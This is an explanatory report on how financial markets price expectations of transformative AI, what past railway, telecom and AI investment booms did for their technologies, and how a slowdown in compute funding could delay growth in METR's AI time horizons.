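AI's predicted effect on interest rates also depends on other assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI leads to new kinds of goods, people may want to save to buy them later. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. Households therefore compete to build up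 wealth, which raises one-year interest rates in the model from about 3% to 10–16%. A year later, Maresca published a different model in which AI progress can lower interest rates, because people who buy safe bonds lose income to those who own risky assets.

### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how interest rates respond to news about AI. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released major models. They measured changes in US government bond yields from several weeks before each release to several weeks after, because some outsiders get early access. To test whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

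Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, moved closer around the release (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). The table gives the probability of yield changes at least as large as those observed if the releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

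| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed it back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and for releases that looked like good news about AI progress. A second test, which assumes less about the timing of releases, gives 3% and 12% for those 17 releases.

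If the textbook formula is right, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Or it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either catastrophe or such abundance that savings become pointless, by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and the formula's assumptions implausible, so they discuss other explanations, including Caballero's.

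His model predicts the direction of the change better than its timing. In the model, interest rates stay high at first and fall later, so yields on long-term bonds should fall most. But around the 17 good-news releases, yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most for those with only a few years to run.

Yields also did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases contained some good news. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

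### Replies to the bond study

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied the releases of 24 closed models and 23 open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the average across all releases was close to zero. The rise around open releases is less certain, because in some tests it could not be distinguished from the general trend. But if the opposite effects are real, investors may be responding to who will profit from AI as well as to how capable it is.

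Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think falling yields could be a sign of optimism. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, so the government can repay its debts more easily and its bonds become safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. At that ratio, the 0.09-point fall they report around 17 releases implies only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release. Under the textbook formula, a similar fall in yields implies slower growth.

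Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in the cost of insuring against a US government default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases. But they had prices only for five-year insurance, while much of the benefit to public finances would come later.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day periods around 26 AI releases, four estimates of this rate fell by totals of 0.23 to 0.35 points, or about 0.01 points per release. This supports the direction that Andrews and Farboodi found, but it is not independent confirmation because most of the release dates are the same. The effect is also much smaller than in the first version of Andrews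 and Farboodi's study. By Björkegren's calculation, that version implied a cumulative fall of 1.5 points from releases in 2023 and 2024 alone.

These results make it hard to infer beliefs about AI from the general level of interest rates. If Chow and colleagues are right, the high yields of late 2026 could mean that investors now expect transformative AI. But the economist Robin Brooks sees rising yields as a symptom of trouble in the market for US government debt (Fortune, 2026). Christensen and Rudebusch attribute only about 20% of the rise in their measure to news about government budgets, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

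### What a high share price can reveal

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond yields because they depend on interest rates as well as AI's success, the company's share of the profits and the price later buyers will pay. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price.

If a company's profits grow steadily, its value is roughly

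value = next year's expected profit / (required return − growth rate of profits)

The required return is what investors want for holding the shares, and it tends to rise with interest rates. The table shows five invented sets of beliefs, each of which makes a company worth $1 trillion.

| What investors believe | Calculation ($bn) |
|---|---|
| AI is a useful product with steady profits | 50 / (8% − 3%) |
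| AI has a 10% chance of enormous profits and will otherwise earn nothing | 10% × 500 / (8% − 3%) |
| AI transforms the economy, but the company keeps only 1% of the gains | 1% × 5,000 / (8% − 3%) |
| AI profits are small, but interest rates stay very low | 20 / (5% − 3%) |
| Someone else will pay $1,080bn for the company next year | 1,080 / 1.08 |

The company can sell new shares on the same terms in every case, so it can buy the same number of chips. But the price would fall for different reasons. A one-percentage-point rise in the required return would cut the value of the company with steady profits by 17%, and that of the company relying on low interest rates by 33%. A failed model might ruin a company whose value depends on a 10% chance of success. A company that investors hold only for resale could collapse without any news about AI.

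## What past technology booms did for the technology

An investment boom can pay for more of a technology that engineers already know how to build, or it can pay them to invent a better one. A country can triple its railway network, for example, without improving the locomotive. If the AI boom resembles that kind of expansion, investors' money mostly lets more people use AI and does little to make the best models more capable. Earlier booms give some evidence on whether it does, but there have been only a few large ones and none closely resembles AI.

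### How large the booms were

The table shows capital spending in the industry at the centre of each boom as a share of its home country's gross domestic product (GDP) in the same year.

| Boom | Year | Capital spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | 1839 | £11.0m | 2.0% |
| British railways, 1840s | 1847 | £43.9m | 7.3% |
| American telecom companies | 2000 | $121bn | 1.2% |
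| Five hyperscalers | 2025 | $416bn | 1.4% |
| Five hyperscalers | 2026 (forecast) | $777bn | 2.5% |
| Five hyperscalers | 2027 (forecast) | $1,080bn | 3.3% |

The railway figures come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a book-length study by Odlyzko, a mathematician who researches financial manias. The hyperscaler rows use GDP estimates from Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026).

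Estimates of the telecom peak vary with the companies they include. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing*, also puts it at 1.2%, and Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%. An analyst cited in Advisor Perspectives' *AI spending boom massive not unprecedented* (2025) puts it at 1%. Hyperscalers therefore passed the telecom peak in either 2025 or 2026, and by 2027 they will probably be spending two to three times as much relative to the economy. That is still less than half of the railway peak. British railway investment in its four heaviest years, 1846 to 1849, totaled about 22% of a year's GDP, while hyperscaler capex from 2024 to 2027 will come to about 8%.

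The AI shares are somewhat too high because they compare worldwide spending with American output and include spending on things like warehouses. But they leave out smaller builders such as xAI and four specialist cloud companies, which spent another $38 billion in 2025 by Wachter and Wachter's count.

Slok, the chief economist of the investment company Apollo, calculates that hyperscalers' capital spending is rising by about 0.85% of GDP a year. Investment in the American housing boom rose by 0.5% of GDP a year at its fastest, and in the telecom boom by about 0.15%. British railway investment grew faster than all three, from 1.0% of GDP in 1844 to 7.3% in 1847.

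### The railway mania of the 1840s

Steam trains had linked Liverpool and Manchester since 1830, so investors in the 1840s knew the technology worked. Parliament had to approve every new line, because railway companies needed legal power to make landowners sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction took several years, so spending peaked in 1847, after share prices had begun to fall. Individuals supplied almost all the money, and at the peak they were spending more than twice as much on railways as the country spent on its armed forces.

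Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly expecting railway revenue of about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. That was ten times the revenue of 1845 and more than 10% of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

| | 1845 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,441 | 7,336 |
| Capital invested so far | £88.5m | £268.7m |
| Yearly revenue | £6.1m | £15.0m |
| Capital per mile | £36,300 | £36,600 |
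| Yearly revenue per £100 of capital | £6.90 | £5.60 |

Shareholders bore the losses. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that originally cost £50 each and once reached £120. By the end of 1849 they had fallen to £20. Charles Darwin's main railway holding was down about 55% from its peak.

Many companies finished their lines anyway, because a small return on the money they had already spent was better than none. In 1850 Parliament approved only eight miles of new railway, yet investment that year was as high as in 1845. Construction can therefore continue for years after investors lose enthusiasm.

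Odlyzko argues that investors had enough information to foresee the losses. In the 1830s, surveyors called traffic takers forecast each railway line's revenue very accurately from the existing traffic on roads and canals. The same method failed badly in the 1840s. Hardly anyone asked how much traffic the finished network would need in total, because both supporters and critics were preoccupied with whether the country could afford to build it.

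Investors were right about railways in the long run. By 1905 railways earned £109.4 million a year, or 6.0% of GDP. But investors had misjudged how quickly demand would grow, and this mistake ruined many of them.

Railway shares also soared and crashed in the 1830s, but the lines that companies had started building then became profitable within a few years. Many people had taken the episode for an ordinary bubble. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) calls it a counterexample to the rule that speculative manias always end badly for investors. Its success also helped cause the disaster of the 1840s, because investors had learned to ignore the sceptics.

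The table shows little evidence that the mania improved the technology. The total capital invested per mile of railway was almost exactly the same in 1852 as in 1845, so companies had not learned to build more cheaply while tripling the network. The figures don't cover engine speed or signal quality, so they can't rule out improvements there.

The mania did spread railways sooner, by a rough estimate of five or six years. In the 1850s, without a mania, Britain added about 380 miles a year. At that pace from 1844 onwards, the network would have reached its 1852 length around 1858. The true gain could be smaller, since the losses of the 1840s may have discouraged building in the 1850s. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles whether the railways had made the mania worthwhile, and they were much less positive than the popular account.

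### The telecom boom of 1996 to 2001

Capital spending by listed American telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Much of it paid for long-distance fibre-optic cable, on which the industry spent more than $100 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure vs the fiber* (2025).

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months helped to justify this. Traffic did grow that fast in 1995 and 1996, but executives, officials and journalists kept repeating the claim after growth had slowed. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic was by then doubling about once a year.

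Doubling every 100 days means growing 12.5-fold a year, or about 25,000-fold in four years. Traffic on the main American networks grew only 13- to 23-fold in four years, from about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000.

In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced one version of the claim about internet traffic growth to an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper. The paper attributed the claim, through another company's publication, to UUNET, one of the largest network operators. Odlyzko added in a later message that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. Other people had mistaken the growth of one company's capacity for the growth of all internet traffic. Investors can misread orders for AI chips in the same way.

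When the boom ended, telecom was the hardest-hit sector. Shareholders and lenders lost heavily, and WorldCom, which owned UUNET, went bankrupt in 2002. That year, companies were using less than 3% of the installed fibre. European phone companies had meanwhile paid governments roughly $100 billion for third-generation mobile licences, and none of that money went into building networks.

During these years, engineers found ways to send many colours of light down one fibre at once, which multiplied the capacity of each cable and made the glut worse. The most ambitious goal was an "all-optical network", which would route data as light without converting it to electrical signals on the way. According to IEEE ComSoc, nobody has built one in the 27 years since.

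Companies also spent far more on research during the telecom and internet boom. Industry's funding of American research and development grew by 8.9% a year after inflation from 1994 to 2000, while government funding slipped. After the crash, total American spending on research fell in 2002 for the first time in almost 50 years, according to *Research and Development*, an official review of the statistics, but it grew again the next year. In the railway mania, by contrast, nearly all the money went into construction.

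### AI's own funding collapses

AI research has lost its funding twice. The first time, in the 1970s, the money came almost entirely from governments rather than investors. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 and concluded that methods which worked on toy problems became hopelessly slow on realistic ones. The British government then ended its support for AI research at most universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency moved its money towards projects with direct military uses.

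Private investors joined in during the 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, and special computers to run them on. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Those figures are for sales, not investment, and $2 billion would have been only about 0.04% of American GDP. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and could not learn from experience. Ordinary workstations became good enough to replace the special computers, and Lisp Machines, which manufactured them, went bankrupt in 1987. Its investors lost their money, and grants and jobs for researchers were cut.

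The AI boom of the 1980s spread expert systems, which turned out to be a dead end. Backpropagation, the technique that trains modern neural networks, became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, and it owed little to the money going into expert systems. A few researchers kept finding ways to improve neural networks through the 1990s, even though money was short, but they could not use these ideas at a large scale until computers became much faster.

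AI researchers kept getting better computers through earlier collapses in AI funding because buyers of personal computers and video games paid for decades of improvements in chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the image-recognition network that began the current era of AI on two graphics cards made for gamers. AI developers can rely less on other buyers now. AI chips use nearly all high-bandwidth memory, for example, so a collapse in AI spending would also cut the money available to develop the next generation of that memory. The earlier collapses are therefore weak evidence that AI hardware would keep improving at its present pace through a new one.

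### Perez's theory of booms and technologies

*Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), by the economist Carlota Perez, gives the best-known explanation of why financial booms accompany new technologies. It divides each technological revolution into two long periods. In the installation period, financiers fund new industries and build infrastructure well ahead of demand. The period ends in a frenzy of speculation and usually a crash. During the turning point that follows, governments and businesses adapt their rules and habits. In the deployment period, established producers take over from speculators in deciding where money goes, and the technology spreads through the whole economy.

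Speculation is useful in this account. A careful investor would not pay for a national network years before it could earn a profit, especially if most of the benefit went to its users. Speculators pay for it by mistake, and the network remains after they lose their money. The railways and the fibre network both fit this description well. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm, applies the account to AI and thinks the frenzy is nearly over.

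Critics object that Perez selects her cases after the fact. She starts with technologies that transformed the economy and looks for a boom near the beginning of each. This method can't show that booms help, because it leaves out booms that led nowhere and technologies that spread without one. Expert systems had a boom and a crash but no deployment period. A defender could say that expert systems were never a technological revolution, but nobody could have known that in 1985.

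The phases also have no fixed length, so people can recognise a turning point only afterwards. Someone who applied the scheme to railways after the crash of 1837 might have expected steady deployment, but the largest mania was still to come. AI could be a late stage of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s or the first stage of a new one, and the scheme makes different predictions in the two cases. The scheme usefully describes how infrastructure can outlive the investors who paid for it, but people can't use it to predict when the AI boom will end or to tell whether the boom makes AI more capable.

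### Does easy money speed up invention?

Statistical studies avoid part of this problem by examining many companies, including those that failed. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) estimated how research spending at American high-tech companies around the research boom of the 1990s depended on earlier research spending, cash flow and money raised by issuing shares.

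Cash flow and new shares had a significant effect on research at young companies but not at mature ones. Young companies have little collateral for bank loans, so they do more research when profits or share sales bring in money. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s research boom. This is plausible partly because young companies did so much of the research. Brown and Petersen (2007) found in *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* that recently listed companies did more than half of the research in five key industries by 2000.

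Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A promising invention may both attract investors and lead a company to raise its research budget, even if the company could have paid for the research some other way. The 2009 study also measures what companies spent on research rather than what they discovered.

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004 and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They compared start-ups funded in quarters when investors backed many new companies with those funded in quarters when investors backed fewer.

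| | Active quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that listed on a stock exchange | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376m | $200m |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only the companies that went public. Start-ups from active quarters failed more often, but the successful ones were worth more and produced patents that later inventors cited more. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors were backing riskier and more original ideas. If investors had only become careless, the successes should have been worse too.

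The pattern held after adjusting for industry, location and year of listing. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised a company's chance of failure from 20% to 35%, but added $54 million to its value if it listed. The same investors changed their behaviour between quiet and busy times, so new investors arriving does not explain the whole result. The larger successes came mainly from experienced investors. Less experienced ones had about as many failures but smaller successes.

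Money might follow good inventions rather than encourage bold ones. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which purchase established businesses. Pension funds and university endowments tend to invest in buyout and venture funds together, so a good year for buyout funds brings more money to start-ups for reasons unrelated to new technology. The effects were larger when the researchers used only the variation in start-up funding linked to buyout fundraising. The test relies on the unprovable assumption that buyout fundraising is unrelated to how risky new inventions will be two years later.

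A rough estimate from these figures is that start-ups funded in an active quarter that later listed produced about 138 patents (213 × 10% × 6.5), compared with about 67 for a quiet quarter. Nearly all of the difference is because investors funded more start-ups in active quarters. Each of these start-ups was no more likely to list and produce a patent than one funded in a quiet quarter, but each patent received about 50% more citations.

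Much of the increase in failures came from the internet bubble. Excluding start-ups funded from 1998 to 2000 cuts the estimated effect on failure by more than half but hardly changes the effect on value at listing. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf review later research on the same question in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*. They stress that a boom can change which companies get money, and on what terms, even if the opportunities are the same.

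Higher stock-market values are a poor guide to whether inventions are better. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, defined an industry as being in a bubble if its shares rose at least 100% in two years, beat the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and gained more than 50% over five years. Among 49 American industries from 1962 to 2017, 74 industry-years met all three conditions.

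The study then used data on about 1.2 million patents. The data included an estimate of how much the owner's share price moved in the three days after each patent was granted. During bubbles, investors valued a patent about 30% more highly, and a company's patents for the year 40–50% more highly. But the patents brought no corresponding improvement in profits, sales or productivity over the next five years.

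A company's inventions normally reduce its rivals' sales and share prices. During bubbles, they still reduced rivals' sales, but rivals' share prices hardly moved. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among investors. Each company's shares belong mostly to people who expect that company to win, so they don't worry about what its rivals invent. If the same is true of AI, investors could together be pricing in more success for the leading developers than one market can provide.

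Patent offices granted 15% more patents per technology class during bubbles. This is consistent with faster invention, but a patent usually takes two or three years to grant, so companies must have done some of the research before the bubble began. The rule for identifying bubbles will also have included some booms in which the high prices were justified, which would make the true gap between prices and results larger than the measured one.

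The three studies support the conclusion that plentiful money pays for more research at young companies and more attempts at risky ideas. None of them measures how fast a whole technology improved, and there is little sign that the average invention becomes more useful during a boom.

### How AI differs from railways and fibre

Unused railway track and fibre can stay useful until demand arrives, but unused AI chips soon become outdated. A cable that lay unused from 2001 to 2006 could still carry as much data as before, and new equipment at its ends could increase its capacity. A chip left idle for five years would perform much worse than new ones. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the AI and fibre booms, points out that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost in the AI boom than it did for fibre.

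Overbuilding would therefore leave less behind than it did in 1847 or 2001, but it could still help researchers until the chips became obsolete. A finished data centre costs far less to run than it did to build, so its owner would do better to rent it out very cheaply than to switch it off. Developers who still had money after a crash could then run far more experiments than before.

AI spending also funds research directly, because developers use much of their computing power for research and development. Railway companies spent their shareholders' money on land, rails and labour. The research boom of the 1990s is therefore a better precedent for AI than the railway mania, and it suggests that investors' money affects how fast the technology improves as well as how many people use it. AI research needs much more equipment than most research did in the 1990s, which probably makes it more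 sensitive to funding. Trained models and new methods also outlast the chips, although better ones soon replace them.

The largest buyers are profitable companies with other businesses, whereas new companies with no other income built most of the lines in the 1840s, and many telecom companies depended on borrowing. Hall and Lerner (2009), in *Financing R&D and Innovation*, report that large established companies prefer to pay for research out of their own funds and manage their cash so that they can. Together with the finding that share issues mattered only for young companies, this suggests that a stock-market crash would affect research at OpenAI and Anthropic more than at Google DeepMind. However, Alphabet is less protected than it was, because its capital spending now exceeds its operating cash flow.

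Odlyzko tested the railway boom by comparing the revenue that investors needed with the size of the economy, and the same test can be applied to AI. By the calculation given earlier, the five hyperscalers would need about $380 billion a year in revenue to recover their capital spending from 2024 to 2026. That is 1.2% of American GDP, much less than the 10% of GDP that railway investors were counting on. But if the companies kept spending $1.1 trillion every year, by the same calculation they would need about $1.45 trillion a year, or 4.5% of GDP, though some of it would come from customers abroad.

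That would be about eleven times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. British railways needed their revenue to rise tenfold, but it rose 2.5-fold in seven years. The two AI developers' combined quarterly revenue grew 5.5-fold in the past year. AI investors therefore have better evidence of demand than railway investors had, provided revenue growth doesn't slow as abruptly as internet traffic growth did after 1996.

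## Forecasting AI capability when funding may slow

If AI revenue slowed that abruptly, lenders and shareholders would probably supply less money, and companies would buy fewer chips. Most forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend, so they can't show how much this would delay a given capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model for estimating that delay. The model's main result is that growth in METR's time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

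### Why the time horizon might follow compute

The model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. A × C is therefore effective compute, and F can be any smooth function that converts it into a time horizon. The second is a simpler version of the earlier research equation, without labour:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

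The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If efficiency grows too fast for the supply of experiments, the bottom of this fraction outgrows the top, and efficiency growth slows. If efficiency grows too slowly, its growth speeds up. It settles where the top and bottom grow equally fast:

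growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Compute has grown so quickly that half of any gap from this rate should close within months. Now let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, so

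growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

This makes the growth rates of compute and the time horizon proportional only if ε stays constant as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which would not have happened if ε had been changing.

The growth rates in these equations are logarithmic. Halving fivefold yearly growth therefore means 2.2-fold growth (√5), not 2.5-fold.

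### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. If ε is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families.

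A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The data covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The slope, ε, was about 0.45, so doubling training compute with unchanged methods lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the larger ones had less text for each weight. Adjusting for this ratio raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The ratio has probably changed less among the models that METR tracks. If some of the flattening is real, each further increase in compute helps less, and a slowdown delays progress more. In a version of the forecasting model that allows for this, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead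 of two.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families. They also estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. The test covers only the effect of training compute, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments rather than on researchers' labour. That question matters more for a forecast in 2026.

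### How long a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030. Under these plans, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. METR reports the task length, or horizon, at which an AI agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. With the slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps to its trend. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

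The forecast is out of date because time horizons have grown much faster than the model assumed. METR's older tasks could reliably measure horizons of up to 16 hours. Growing from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings (2^3.4 ≈ 167/16). At the faster pace of 3.5 months per doubling, that is about 12 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes seven months and the total is about 24 months, a delay of about a year.

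By November 2026 the best models had already reached about 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. They need only 2.1 more doublings to reach a month:

| Starting horizon | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 15 months | 7 months |

On the current trend, a one-month horizon would arrive around the end of June 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins.

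The doubling time is more reliable than the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the projected date of a one-month horizon by about four months.

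Individual models are even harder to measure. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, her median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, so a well-informed forecaster using the same data proved too cautious within a year.

Fithian found that time horizons lengthen more easily between 3 and 30 minutes than beyond, which suggests that future growth may be slower than past growth. Models passed through this range during the years that Whitfill and colleagues used, so the historical link between compute and time horizon may overstate how much more compute would help with longer tasks.

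An AI that can complete month-long tasks on METR's benchmark may also manage only much shorter tasks in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the internal estimates were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, a 133-fold and a 177-fold gap. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold. The gap could be smaller if some of the internal tasks were impossible for anyone, and the comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic. Even so, a delay in reaching a one-month benchmark horizon differs from a delay in AI that can do an employee's job for a month.

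### What changes when AI does the research

In their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only a shortage of experiments limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They say their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

The assumption looks too strong in 2026. The model requires compute and the time horizon to grow in step, but the horizon's doubling time has fallen from 7 months to 3.6 months. At the historical ratio, compute would have had to grow about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold (5^(7/3.6) ≈ 23), but OpenAI's total compute took two years to grow 17-fold. METR's assessment of Anthropic also found a speed-up that faster growth in training compute did not explain. The annual rise in Anthropic's internal capability score went from about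 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the assessment.

Some of the faster growth may still come from compute that the model does not track well. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which started with a tiny share of compute and so could grow much faster than the total. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share. A doubling time of 3.6 months matches the tenfold yearly growth that the essay reported, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

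An appendix to the paper by Whitfill and colleagues adds labour, L, to the research equation:

growth of Y = ε × [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × growth of compute + (λ/β) × α × growth of L]

Here α is labour's weight in research, about 0.67 at OpenAI, and λ/β is about 0.95. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The table uses the same formula with faster labour growth, which AI help could supply, and with compute normally growing fivefold a year.

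| Yearly growth in research labour | Predicted doubling time | Fall in horizon growth if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (staff only) | 7.6 months | 44% |
| 4-fold | 6.1 months | 35% |
| 10-fold | 5.1 months | 30% |

AI help therefore reduces the effect of a compute slowdown, but compute still matters a great deal. If compute growth halves, applying these percentages to the November 2026 trend puts a one-month horizon 11 to 13 months away, compared with 15 months under strict proportionality. Even tenfold growth in labour does not produce a doubling time of 3.6 months, so a change in methods or in the kinds of task developers train for probably also contributed.

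The table treats AI labour as if it were free, but AI researchers run on chips. Suppose they do all the research, and their number rises in proportion to both the compute available and the efficiency of algorithms. Progress then keeps accelerating without new chips only if (λ/β) × α is greater than 1. With the values above it is 0.64, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow. The growth of efficiency would eventually settle at

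(λ/β) / (1 − 0.64) = 2.6 times the growth of compute

compared with 0.95 times in the original model. Halving the growth of compute would again halve the growth of the time horizon, from a much higher starting rate. Short of a singularity, automated research makes each additional chip more valuable and makes progress at least as dependent on funding as before.

This conclusion could fail if AI researchers become better as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency tripled their useful labour, the critical value would rise from 0.64 to about 1.01, just enough for the loop to sustain itself. Current models still seem to fall short on judgement, such as choosing which idea to pursue. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations of AI systems in new METR tests, and METR's staff judged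 none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The evidence from 2026 contradicts a model of AI progress in which labour plays no part, but it does not show that progress can already keep accelerating without more chips.

### What a fall in funding would do

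If investors lost confidence in January 2027, builders would still finish most of the data centres due to open that year, because they would already have spent much of the money. Suppliers would also deliver the chips that customers had committed to buy, and chips are in use within about six months of sale. The world's stock of AI compute might therefore keep growing at almost its old rate until the middle of the year.

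The table shows what could happen afterwards. It uses the compute stock's growth rates, calculated earlier, and assumes that the time horizon's growth rate changes in proportion to them, so it probably overstates the delay. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

| Spending on AI chips | Yearly growth of the compute stock | Doubling time of the horizon | One-year horizon arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
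| Keeps rising on trend | 2.5-fold | 3.6 months | Mid-2028 |
| Stops rising | 1.9-fold | 5.2 months | Early 2029 |
| Falls by half | 1.4-fold | 8.9 months | Early 2030 |

In all three cases, a one-month horizon arrives in about June 2027. A crash at the start of that year would come too late to change the date much, but if it lasted, it could delay the next milestone by a year and a half.

Leading developers could do better or worse than these averages, depending partly on chip rental prices. If customers lost interest in AI, many chips would stand idle. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year in total but only $0.9 billion a year to run, so its owner could cut prices by almost 90% and still cover running costs. A developer whose budget fell by 40% while rents fell by half could rent 20% more compute than before (0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2).

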